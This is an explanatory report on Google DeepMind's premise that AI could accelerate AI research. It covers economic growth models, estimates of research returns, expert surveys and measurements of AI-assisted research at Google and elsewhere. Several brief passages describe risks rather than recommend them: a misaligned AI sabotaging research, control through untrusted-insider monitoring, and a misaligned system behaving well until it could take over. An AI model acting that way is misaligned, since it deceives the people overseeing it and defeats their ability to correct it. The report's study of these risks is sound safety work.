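# Google DeepMind's premise that AI could accelerate AI development, and what it implies for safety research

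## What Google DeepMind assumed and what it concluded

The acceleration premise is the assumption that AI systems able to automate research could plausibly start a feedback loop of ever faster AI progress. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted it in April 2025 as one of five core assumptions behind its plan for making very capable AI systems safe. The statistician I. J. Good had described the underlying idea in 1959, when he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would then occur. Google DeepMind concluded that if AI research may speed up in this way, safety research has to speed up too, and AI systems will have to do some of it.

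### The paper and its assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to prevent "severe harm" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity. Their example of AGI is a system that equals or beats 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave society to decide the exact threshold for severe harm. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly meets it, but a fatal self-driving car crash does not, since human drivers cause such crashes regularly.

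For most risks they favor releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Severe harm rules that out, because nobody can afford to wait for the first case. Safety researchers therefore have to prepare for systems that do not exist yet, and to do that they need some picture of how such systems will come about. The five assumptions supply the picture:

1. **Current paradigm continuation:** for the foreseeable future, developers will keep building the leading AI systems as they do now, by applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to learning and search.
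2. **No human ceiling:** AI capabilities will not stop improving once they match those of the most capable people.
3. **Uncertain timelines:** nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and arrival by 2030 is plausible.
4. **Potential for accelerating improvement:** this is the acceleration premise.
5. **Approximate continuity:** general AI capability will make no large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort.

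*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's public announcement of the paper, left out the fourth assumption and did not mention that the company was also planning for runaway progress. It dealt mainly with misuse of AI by people and with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

### What the premise claims

In their extended abstract, Shah and colleagues state the premise that the world could plausibly enter a phase of accelerating growth as AI systems automate scientific research and development. Automated research would make AI systems more numerous and more efficient, and those systems would automate more research, creating a "runaway positive feedback loop". In Section 3.4, they repeat that putting AI to work "could plausibly lead to a phase of accelerating growth" and conclude that planners should take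 the prospect seriously.

Both versions are claims about plausibility. Shah and colleagues do not predict that the loop will happen or give a probability of their own. Even at their most confident, when summing up their evidence, they speak of "strong arguments for the possibility" of rapid acceleration and add that it could plausibly begin in the near future. This makes the premise hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that the loop is too unlikely to be worth planning for, not just that it would probably fail to take off.

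The assumption refers to "scientific research and development", which covers far more than work on AI. In the same summary, Shah and colleagues imagine factories that machines build without human help and a large rise in energy use, so their claim is about the whole economy. The safety argument depends only on the narrower claim that AI research itself speeds up. Their three supporting claims concern both the wider economy and AI research: that the economics literature allows for extremely rapid growth, that the returns to software research could be high enough to sustain it, and that surveys of AI researchers are consistent with it.

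In the narrower loop, which Shah and colleagues call recursive improvement, AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI, such as programming experiments or assembling training data. This work produces better systems, or ones that need less computing power, so that a laboratory can run more copies on the chips it already has. With more or better AI researchers, the laboratory makes the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats.

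A loop of this kind does not have to accelerate. Google DeepMind distinguishes the possible outcomes using the terms "Foom" and "Fizzle", as Ege Erdil and colleagues defined them in 2024. Suppose that a laboratory makes its AI software twice as good. In Foom, the AI systems' research output then more than doubles, so each round of improvement leads to a bigger one and technological progress accelerates. In Fizzle, their research output rises but less than doubles, so each round brings a smaller gain than the last and progress slows down. AI systems may be doing all of the research in either case, so complete automation does not guarantee acceleration. Much depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In these terms, the acceleration premise is that Foom is plausible.

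Shah and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will do much the same kinds of AI research as human researchers do, such as the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues. They do not expect a system to edit its own weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and they leave the risks of that ability to later work. This makes the premise easier to study, because measurements of how well today's systems perform familiar research tasks, and how much time they save, are direct evidence about it.

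Google DeepMind sees two dangers in recursive improvement. A misaligned system could sabotage the research it is given, but the company regards this as another form of misalignment, which its general methods should handle. The larger danger is that AI systems could acquire unforeseen capabilities so quickly that no one would have worked out how to make those capabilities safe.

### How progress could leap and still be continuous

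The premise allows for runaway AI progress, and the fifth assumption, approximate continuity, is that there will be no large jumps. These are compatible because Shah and colleagues assume that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, and they explicitly assume nothing about its pace in calendar time.

Suppose that capability rises by one step every time total research effort doubles, and that the next doubling would take a human staff two years but automated researchers only two months. Plotted against time, capability would suddenly turn upward, but plotted against research effort it would follow the same curve as before, because the automated work counts as effort too. Shah and colleagues accept that AI systems with expert-level skill at machine-learning research could well bring a large, discontinuous jump in capability with respect to time.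 They argue that approximate continuity would still hold, because the acceleration would come from a surge in one of the inputs.

Google DeepMind uses the same reasoning to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who listed features of the search for better AI designs, including cycles and recursion, that could produce explosive progress. It agrees that such feedback loops can drastically accelerate progress in calendar time, but denies that they will produce jumps relative to inputs.

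In a footnote, Google DeepMind counts sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, which would break the assumption, because the consequences would be much the same. Acceleration here is again measured relative to inputs. A million automated researchers doing ten years of work in one year would not break the assumption, but a modest amount of extra research that produced an enormous gain in general capability would. Google DeepMind's example of a step too large to handle is a single leap from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. It thinks developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem in that case. It can accept smaller surprises if they are rare and confined to narrow skills.

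The plan depends heavily on approximate continuity, which allows Shah and colleagues to test their methods step by step on existing systems and to defer some risks, including those peculiar to superintelligence, until more evidence comes in. But progress that is smooth relative to research effort can still be abrupt in calendar time, leaving a safety team two months where it expected two years. The paper addresses this problem only in passing. Shah and colleagues write that with substantial help from AI in safety planning and monitoring, a leap in calendar time would look closer to the trend when measured against the cognitive labor that went into preparing for it. Elsewhere they make their deferral of risks conditional on accelerating safety research "in parallel". The safety conclusion therefore follows from the two assumptions together. Continuity provides steps to learn from, acceleration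 shortens each step, and AI labor is supposed to make up for the lost time. Co-author Samuel Albanie also treated the two assumptions as a single topic when he discussed the paper in July 2025 on the podcast AXRP (2025).

Rohin Shah, the lead author and the company's head of AGI safety and alignment, returned to the value of advance warning in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Speaking for himself and not for Google, Shah expected that researchers would see many of the problems behind misalignment in advance, such as the difficulty of overseeing AI systems, and could work on them by trial and revision. But he also described a threshold that exists however smooth progress is. At some point AI systems go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and safety methods tested before that point have to keep working after it. A misaligned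 system that could identify that point could behave well until it got there.

### What follows for safety research

Shah and colleagues draw the safety conclusion in several places, much more strongly in some than in others. In the extended abstract, they write most mildly that reducing risk "may involve AI taking on more tasks involved in AI safety". They add that their approach does not primarily aim at a system that can conduct safety research, though others could adapt it to do so. In the discussion of approximate continuity, they say they "will likely need" significant AI assistance with safety planning and monitoring. In Section 3.4, they write without hedging that risk mitigation "must also ultimately be significantly accelerated through AI assistance". In Section 3.2, they say they believe it will be necessary for AI to perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to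 AI safety".

Timing explains some of this spread. Section 3.2 describes a gradual handover in which AI tools first assist human researchers, then take on increasingly complex research and engineering tasks, and eventually do most of the thinking. "May involve" could describe the early part of this handover and "vast majority" the end. An unstated condition also explains some of the spread. The premise is only that acceleration is plausible, so the "must" in Section 3.4 makes most sense as a statement about what safety research would need if AI development did accelerate.

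Shah and colleagues derive the strongest version of their conclusion from the assumption that AI has no human ceiling, not from the acceleration premise. Once AI systems surpass people, people can no longer keep up with them unaided. That argument would hold even if AI improved at a steady pace and Fizzle was the right description. Acceleration makes AI-assisted safety research (the use of AI systems to do part or most of the work of making AI safe) more urgent, because it leaves less calendar time for the handover. Evidence against Foom would therefore weaken the case for hurrying but leave much of the case for such research intact.

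Shah and colleagues think that in the near term, AI will speed up tasks common to safety and capabilities research, such as implementing experiments and creating datasets, so both should accelerate at roughly similar rates. They find it hard to predict which will gain more after that. They write that if capabilities research pulls ahead, developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety, but they leave the details until the strengths and weaknesses of future systems are known. They expect the handover to AI to be a period of elevated risk, with important decisions to make in little time, and they stress that people will need efficient ways to check the safety research that AI produces.

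Google DeepMind calls the last stage of this path "bootstrapping". Once people have aligned one generation of AI systems, those systems design the next and align it better than people could. This works only if the earlier systems really are aligned. The paper's fallback is to treat a model as an untrusted insider and surround it with monitoring and access controls, which are meant to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm. They cannot make such a model do its best at research, and sabotage may be hard to spot in novel research.

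Shah and colleagues contrast their position with OpenAI's 2022 plan, by Jan Leike and colleagues, which focused on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They agree that developers should automate this research when they can, but they see automation as a way to accelerate it, "rather than as the primary aim to which we should aspire". Their priority is protections that developers could quickly add to models built with current methods, because very capable systems might arrive soon. A developer following this plan would still have these protections if automated safety researchers came late or did poor work. The two positions differ much less in the long run than over the next few years, since a plan that ends with AI doing the vast majority of the cognitive labor also eventually depends on automated safety research that people can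 trust.

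## Growth models, estimates of research returns and expert surveys

Google DeepMind gives three kinds of evidence for the acceleration premise. The estimates of returns to software research matter most, because only they measure something about recursive improvement. Researchers have since published higher estimates, but they have also given a better reason to distrust them, which is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and those experiments require chips.

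### The economy and the laboratory

Economists disagree widely about how AI will affect growth. Shah and colleagues cite William Nordhaus, who asked in 2021 how easily information can replace the other inputs to production and concluded that annual growth of 20 percent was a century or more away. Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9 percent to US output over ten years.

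Others think very fast growth is possible. Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to nearly all of it. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed growth models the same year and found that AI could raise growth dramatically in a range of them. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed 12 arguments and gave even odds that AI would make the economy grow roughly ten times faster by the end of the century. In a 2025 model by Erdil and colleagues, world output could be growing by more than 30 percent a year in 2045.

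Some of these forecasts are compatible, since Acemoglu looked ten years ahead and Erdil and Besiroglu looked to 2100. Where they conflict, much depends on how easily machines can substitute for labor and other inputs. If machines can do practically all labor, an economy can add workers as fast as it can build machines, and growth can keep accelerating. But if some inputs stay scarce, they limit growth even when cognitive work becomes abundant.

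Most of these forecasts concern the whole economy, so they bear only indirectly on the premise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" AI capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate without economic growth accelerating. Nordhaus and Acemoglu could therefore be right about the economy even if Google DeepMind is right about AI research. Davidson's three-year estimate is more directly relevant to the premise than the other figures because it concerns how fast AI's own abilities would grow.

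### When automated research speeds up

To study the narrower loop, Erdil and colleagues (2024) used an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for the growth of technology:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and the left side is its growth rate. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant for their general productivity. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input helps, with each doubling of I multiplying the growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate from the same research input falls by a factor of 2^β.

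Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many of them, so I = cA, where c depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If the exponent λ − β is positive, the percentage growth rate keeps rising as the software improves. Economists express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Growth is then hyperbolic, and Davidson calls the result a "software-only singularity". If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the outcome is Fizzle.

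For an example, let β be 0.5 and let software efficiency start out growing at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Returns to research (r) | Years to a tenfold improvement | Years to a thousandfold improvement | Annual growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 200% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 100% |
| 0.83 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 56% |

The fastest and slowest cases reach a tenfold improvement less than six months apart, and nobody measures software efficiency precisely enough to distinguish them with confidence at that stage. The gap grows to more than four years at a thousandfold improvement, but by then the laboratory is already dealing with the effects. Even in the slowest case, software improves a thousandfold in under ten years while its growth rate steadily falls.

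### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 (standard error 0.15). A value of 1 is slightly more than one standard error away, so the chess data do not exclude it. Their median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but the differences from 1 were not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues' claim that returns could be high enough is a fair reading of these estimates, although the field with the best data had the lowest one.

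Newer estimates of r are higher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, used the number of scientific papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent credible interval was about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The other two intervals included 1, and the wider one ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

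Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what these figures would mean after full automation. Their group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 31 percent. Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, and from that starting rate, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. This is much faster than in the example above because the difference between λ and β, which determines how sharply progress accelerates, is 0.39 here and 0.1 in the example. The ratio of λ to β determines only whether progress accelerates.

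An average λ of 1.40 is suspicious, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that λ is at most 1 in Jones's model, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. One possible explanation, from Chan and colleagues, is that computing power grew very quickly in the same years, so the estimates may attribute to researchers some gains that only larger machines made possible. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

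Other errors could push the estimate up. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another. Language models, for example, rely on a technique inspired by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader count including academic work might raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

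Another problem with A is that the equation treats better software as providing only more automated researchers, when a laboratory would also get more capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. Efficiency gains let a chip do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks in this model are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If a laboratory gained only efficiency, the tasks left to its human staff would eventually limit its progress. Capability gains would loosen that limit, but it is hard to say how much they would add to r because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher could replace.

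### How far experiments limit progress

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the model is simplified in two ways. It treats research as pure thinking, although researchers also have to run experiments, often on large numbers of chips. This pushes its growth estimates too high. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more, which pushes the estimates too low. Which error is larger depends on how well one input can replace another within an AI laboratory, a version of the question that divides the economists.

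As a simple estimate, Ho and Whitfill guessed that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and inferred that computing power accounts for two-thirds of the response when research inputs grow. If automated researchers multiplied while the chips available for experiments stayed the same, they would produce only the remaining third of the response, which divides every estimate of r by three. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to about 1.07. On this assumption, full automation would very probably end in Fizzle.

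Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022, rather than from counts of papers. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, even before the division by three. This method is also incomplete, because it leaves out research done elsewhere that benefits OpenAI.

The assumption about substitution therefore matters more than the choice among published values of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from company data how easily research labor and computing power can substitute for each other. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so extra research labor could make up for scarce chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments becoming more demanding as models get larger, the two were strong complements, with almost no room to replace one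 with the other. In that case, more automated researchers would achieve little without more chips.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a laboratory can learn what works in a huge model by testing small ones. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some methods work well only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they use little.

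Even a real shortage of chips might leave room for a large speed-up. The forum essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies a standard economic formula in which a parameter, ρ, measures how easily inputs replace each other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits total output. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. This ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If the formula gives both inputs equal weight, a value of −1 allows only a doubling.

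These calculations mostly describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or chips. They multiplied three effects: that of research effort on algorithms, of better algorithms on AI capability, and of greater capability on research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found that each extra point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

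Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per index point, which puts the loop at a little over half the required strength. They take a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff and spread it over the 16 index points between the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop may be weaker still. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also left out the extra chips that a company can buy as its revenue grows.

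### Acceleration without a singularity

In the Jones equation, software efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time if r is above 1. In the example above, where r is 1.2, this takes ten years. Ord argues that this result is largely a product of the mathematics, which treats improvement as continuous. In reality, each trip around the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because someone has to design, train and test the next system.

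A thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates why the minimum time needed for each improvement matters. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and after four years they have completed infinitely many doublings. But if each doubling takes at least a month, only a finite number fit into any period, so speed stays finite however large each improvement is.

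Ord thinks such a minimum cycle length is likely. AI would first shorten the cycle, and the growth rate would rise. Once the cycle could get no shorter, growth might become a very fast exponential, then level off as the systems approached some limit. The acceleration premise requires only that the growth rate rise at first, so it could hold even if a singularity is impossible. A lasting tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress each year, even if the growth rate then stopped rising.

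The limit on software efficiency could also be far away. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI automates AI research, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

Ord also argues that returns above 1 over some period are evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are evidence against it, but neither is conclusive because the relationship can change later. Ord suggests tracking generation times as well, and considers requiring companies to report them.

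Google DeepMind returned to the subject in June 2026 with *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It examines how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, which it describes as exceeding the abilities of large human organizations. Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the 2025 one. *From AGI to ASI* describes several routes to recursive improvement. AI systems can write better code and design better chips for their successors. They can produce training data for later systems, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Groups of AI systems might also divide their work, become more efficient, and use the savings to run larger and more specialized groups. The Jones equation fits the first route best, since A measures the efficiency of software.

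They conclude that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is perhaps only a minor obstacle. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company could multiply its automated researchers by 20 within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This comparison shows how quickly a laboratory could expand its workforce once, but it does not settle whether r is above 1, which depends on whether the workforce can keep growing faster than the problems get harder.

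Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers. To keep improving, AI systems need a fast and reliable way to tell whether a change has made them better. People can judge this while they still understand the work, but no one knows how to evaluate general abilities beyond the human level. Without such a test, the loop could stall, or the systems could get worse. Past data on r are of little help with this problem, because researchers could still judge the systems they were improving. Experiments also take time even when the researchers are AI systems, and building better chips involves physical work that software cannot speed up at will. Genewein and colleagues call the dynamics of recursive improvement "poorly understood" and say that it might fizzle out relatively quickly. A year after the original paper, Google DeepMind's researchers had identified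 more obstacles, but their forecast was no firmer.

### What AI researchers expect

Shah and colleagues' remaining evidence comes from two questions in Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers. Both concern what would follow the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first was how likely it is that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. Since 2016, most respondents have answered "quite likely", "likely" or "about even chance", the three highest of five options. The second was the probability of explosive growth within two years of that point, and the median answer was 20 percent.

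The majority on the five-year question includes everyone who thought the chances were about even, so it is weaker support than it first appears. Both questions also cover only the period after machines outperform people at every task. The loop in the premise could begin well before then, once AI can do AI research, and the fastest progress might already be over by the time that period starts. AI researchers know what their own work involves, but this gives them no special knowledge of the returns to research across a whole field, which economists have struggled to measure. Their answers do show that many people close to the work take the possibility seriously, which is some support for a premise about plausibility.

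In August 2025 the AI evaluation group METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues report a median estimate of 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. A threefold speed-up is much smaller than the tenfold one in Grace's surveys, but this forecast does not depend on human-level AI arriving first, and it can be checked in a few years.

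Jack Clark of Anthropic made a bolder forecast in May 2026, giving a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. His forecast is about automation, and it could come true even if r is below 1.

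## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Most of the growth models describe a laboratory where AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, but AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's code. If partial automation speeds up research much, the effect should be starting to show. Measurements so far show large gains on particular tasks but no clear rise in the pace of AI research as a whole.

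### What Google found in its own research

Google DeepMind checked whether AI was speeding up the company's own research when it launched Gemini 4 Argon, the first of its Gemini 4 models, in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning that the whole process of producing a better model had not sped up significantly. It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved.

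Coding practice can change a great deal without end-to-end acceleration. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Other press accounts of Google's findings put the share of changes made by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, at 11.9 percent in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. Since 88 and 11.9 add up to almost 100, the two figures may describe the same split, with agents working largely alone on about one change in eight.

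Heavy AI involvement in coding doubled within five months, but Google found no significant change in the speed of research. This is good evidence that writing code was not the main bottleneck in research. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because five months is a short time to train a new model, and improvements that agents helped make in September might appear only in later models.

Argon is also much better at research tasks than some recent models. According to the same press accounts, it succeeded in about half of its runs on 74 research-engineering tasks, compared with 27 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This measures what AI could do if researchers gave it the work, but not how much of their work consists of such tasks.

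### What a straight line on a capability index can rule out

The press accounts also describe evidence from a capability index built from 92 benchmarks. The index rose in a straight line for two years, and Argon scored above that line.

Indexes of this kind exist because no single benchmark is useful for long. A test hard enough for this year's models tells researchers nothing about models from three years ago, which would all have scored close to zero. One common solution, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to mathematics, is to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

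σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Fitting θ, b and a to all the results puts every model on one scale, even if some models never took the same test.

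The points on such a scale have no natural meaning, so a steady rise in points does not necessarily mean steady progress in anything else. METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this length before looking for a trend, so a straight line in its results means that task length is growing exponentially.

A straight line over two years makes it unlikely that progress, as the index measures it, sped up a lot early in the period and stayed fast. It is weak evidence about the last few months, which contribute few models. It also cannot show what progress would have been without AI, because the line would look the same if new ideas were becoming harder to find and automation was making up the loss. The line is also weak evidence about returns to research after full automation, because the period it covers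 came before that.

Argon's position above the line is not strong evidence for automation either. A better training method, more computing power or chance could put one model there. If automation were the cause, later models should rise further and further above the old trend.

### Kavukcuoglu's account of the Gemini 4 models

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, gave automation much more credit in two November interviews, both covered in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). In a Google DeepMind podcast episode published on November 19, he said that AI agents control part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and run experiments on it. In an interview published by the *Financial Times* ten days later, he attributed Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases to advances in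 recursive improvement.

The podcast statement is the more specific of the two. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents choose experiments, manage budgets and carry out the work. This goes well beyond writing code, since deciding what to test is one of the harder parts of research to automate. But Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control, and Kavukcuoglu added that full recursive improvement was still far away.

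The newspaper statement is vaguer. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the interview never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement", which are the newspaper's summary. The interview also gives no figure for how much the technique helped.

This could be consistent with Google's October finding. The code figures behind that finding stop in September, and Google had released three more models by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke. Also, Google asked whether research as a whole had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where recent gains had come from. AI could account for much of a laboratory's progress without making that progress faster than before, if its help mainly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

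Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but this does not establish that AI sped up its research. The models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a laboratory can release several such variants after a single round of research. Kavukcuoglu credited a run of models that includes Argon to recursive improvement, which is in some tension with Google's October finding of no significant acceleration with Argon. The October finding deserves more weight for now because Google based it on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave none and was speaking a month after worries about AI spending had cut the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, by about half a trillion dollars in a day.

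### Faster progress since 2024, and a rival explanation

Capabilities across the industry have accelerated on some measures. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four: its own Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to hyperbolic growth. To guard against overfitting, it fitted each curve to results from earlier AI models and scored it on how well it predicted results over the following six months.

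Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress accelerated rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

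This suggests that a change of method caused the acceleration in 2024. Around then, developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning and to let models use more computing power on each answer. A new method of this kind raises the rate of progress once, while a feedback loop should keep raising it. Epoch AI's data favor a single increase, though not decisively, because several curves that keep accelerating also fit individual measures well.

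The same result may explain why Google's index rose in a straight line while Epoch AI found acceleration. Google's two-year trend runs from autumn 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, to autumn 2026, so its line could be the steeper of Epoch AI's two lines.

Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. It gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such problems. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

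### Whether discoveries are coming faster

*How much has discovery accelerated?*, a collection of public data from August 2026, tracks what people and AI systems have found, whereas benchmarks measure what AI systems can do. Discoveries have risen most steeply in software security. Developers of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count went from 6 to 39 by early August. Mathematics had also sped up by then, though less measurably, and the data end before that autumn's AI proofs.

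The data on algorithmic efficiency, which matter most to the acceleration premise, show no clear change in the rate of progress. The collection covers seven series, including one for the chess program Stockfish, whose software has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of acceleration. The series closest to AI research comes from a public contest to train a small language model, nanoGPT, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen roughly 700-fold since 2019, but only five of the contributions came from AI, and they account for a fairly small part of that reduction. Contestants have set records regularly since September 2025, after a slow start to that year, and some may have used AI without crediting it, so a modest speed-up is possible.

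Finding so little in this field is surprising, since researchers have shown that cheap AI systems can beat existing records on several optimization problems. Differences in spending may explain part of it, because companies have paid for huge searches for security flaws. Secrecy may explain more, because a laboratory that finds a better way to train its models has good reason to keep it to itself. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, so contestants may not have had the best tools. The public record is therefore better evidence about researchers using public models than about the leading laboratories.

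The laboratories have announced some gains of their own. OpenAI had its model GPT-5.6 Sol launch and monitor the training of a component that helps its models produce text faster, and the result was more than 15 percent more efficient. This is a real example of recursive improvement. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. This cut total training time by 1 percent, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time.

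These gains are small compared with ordinary progress. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated, it improves by 15 percent in about four weeks and by 1 percent in two days. A laboratory would need a steady stream of such discoveries, beyond those its staff would have made anyway, to change the overall trend noticeably.

### How much time AI saves

An early randomized trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. In the first half of 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 open-source developers real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterward they still believed it had.

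The tools tested in that experiment are now out of date. When METR repeated it with newer ones, the estimates pointed toward a speed-up, but METR did not trust them. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some did not take part and others left out the tasks on which they thought AI would help most. This probably made the measured benefit too small. Such trials have also become hard to run, because a fair comparison needs people who are willing to work without AI.

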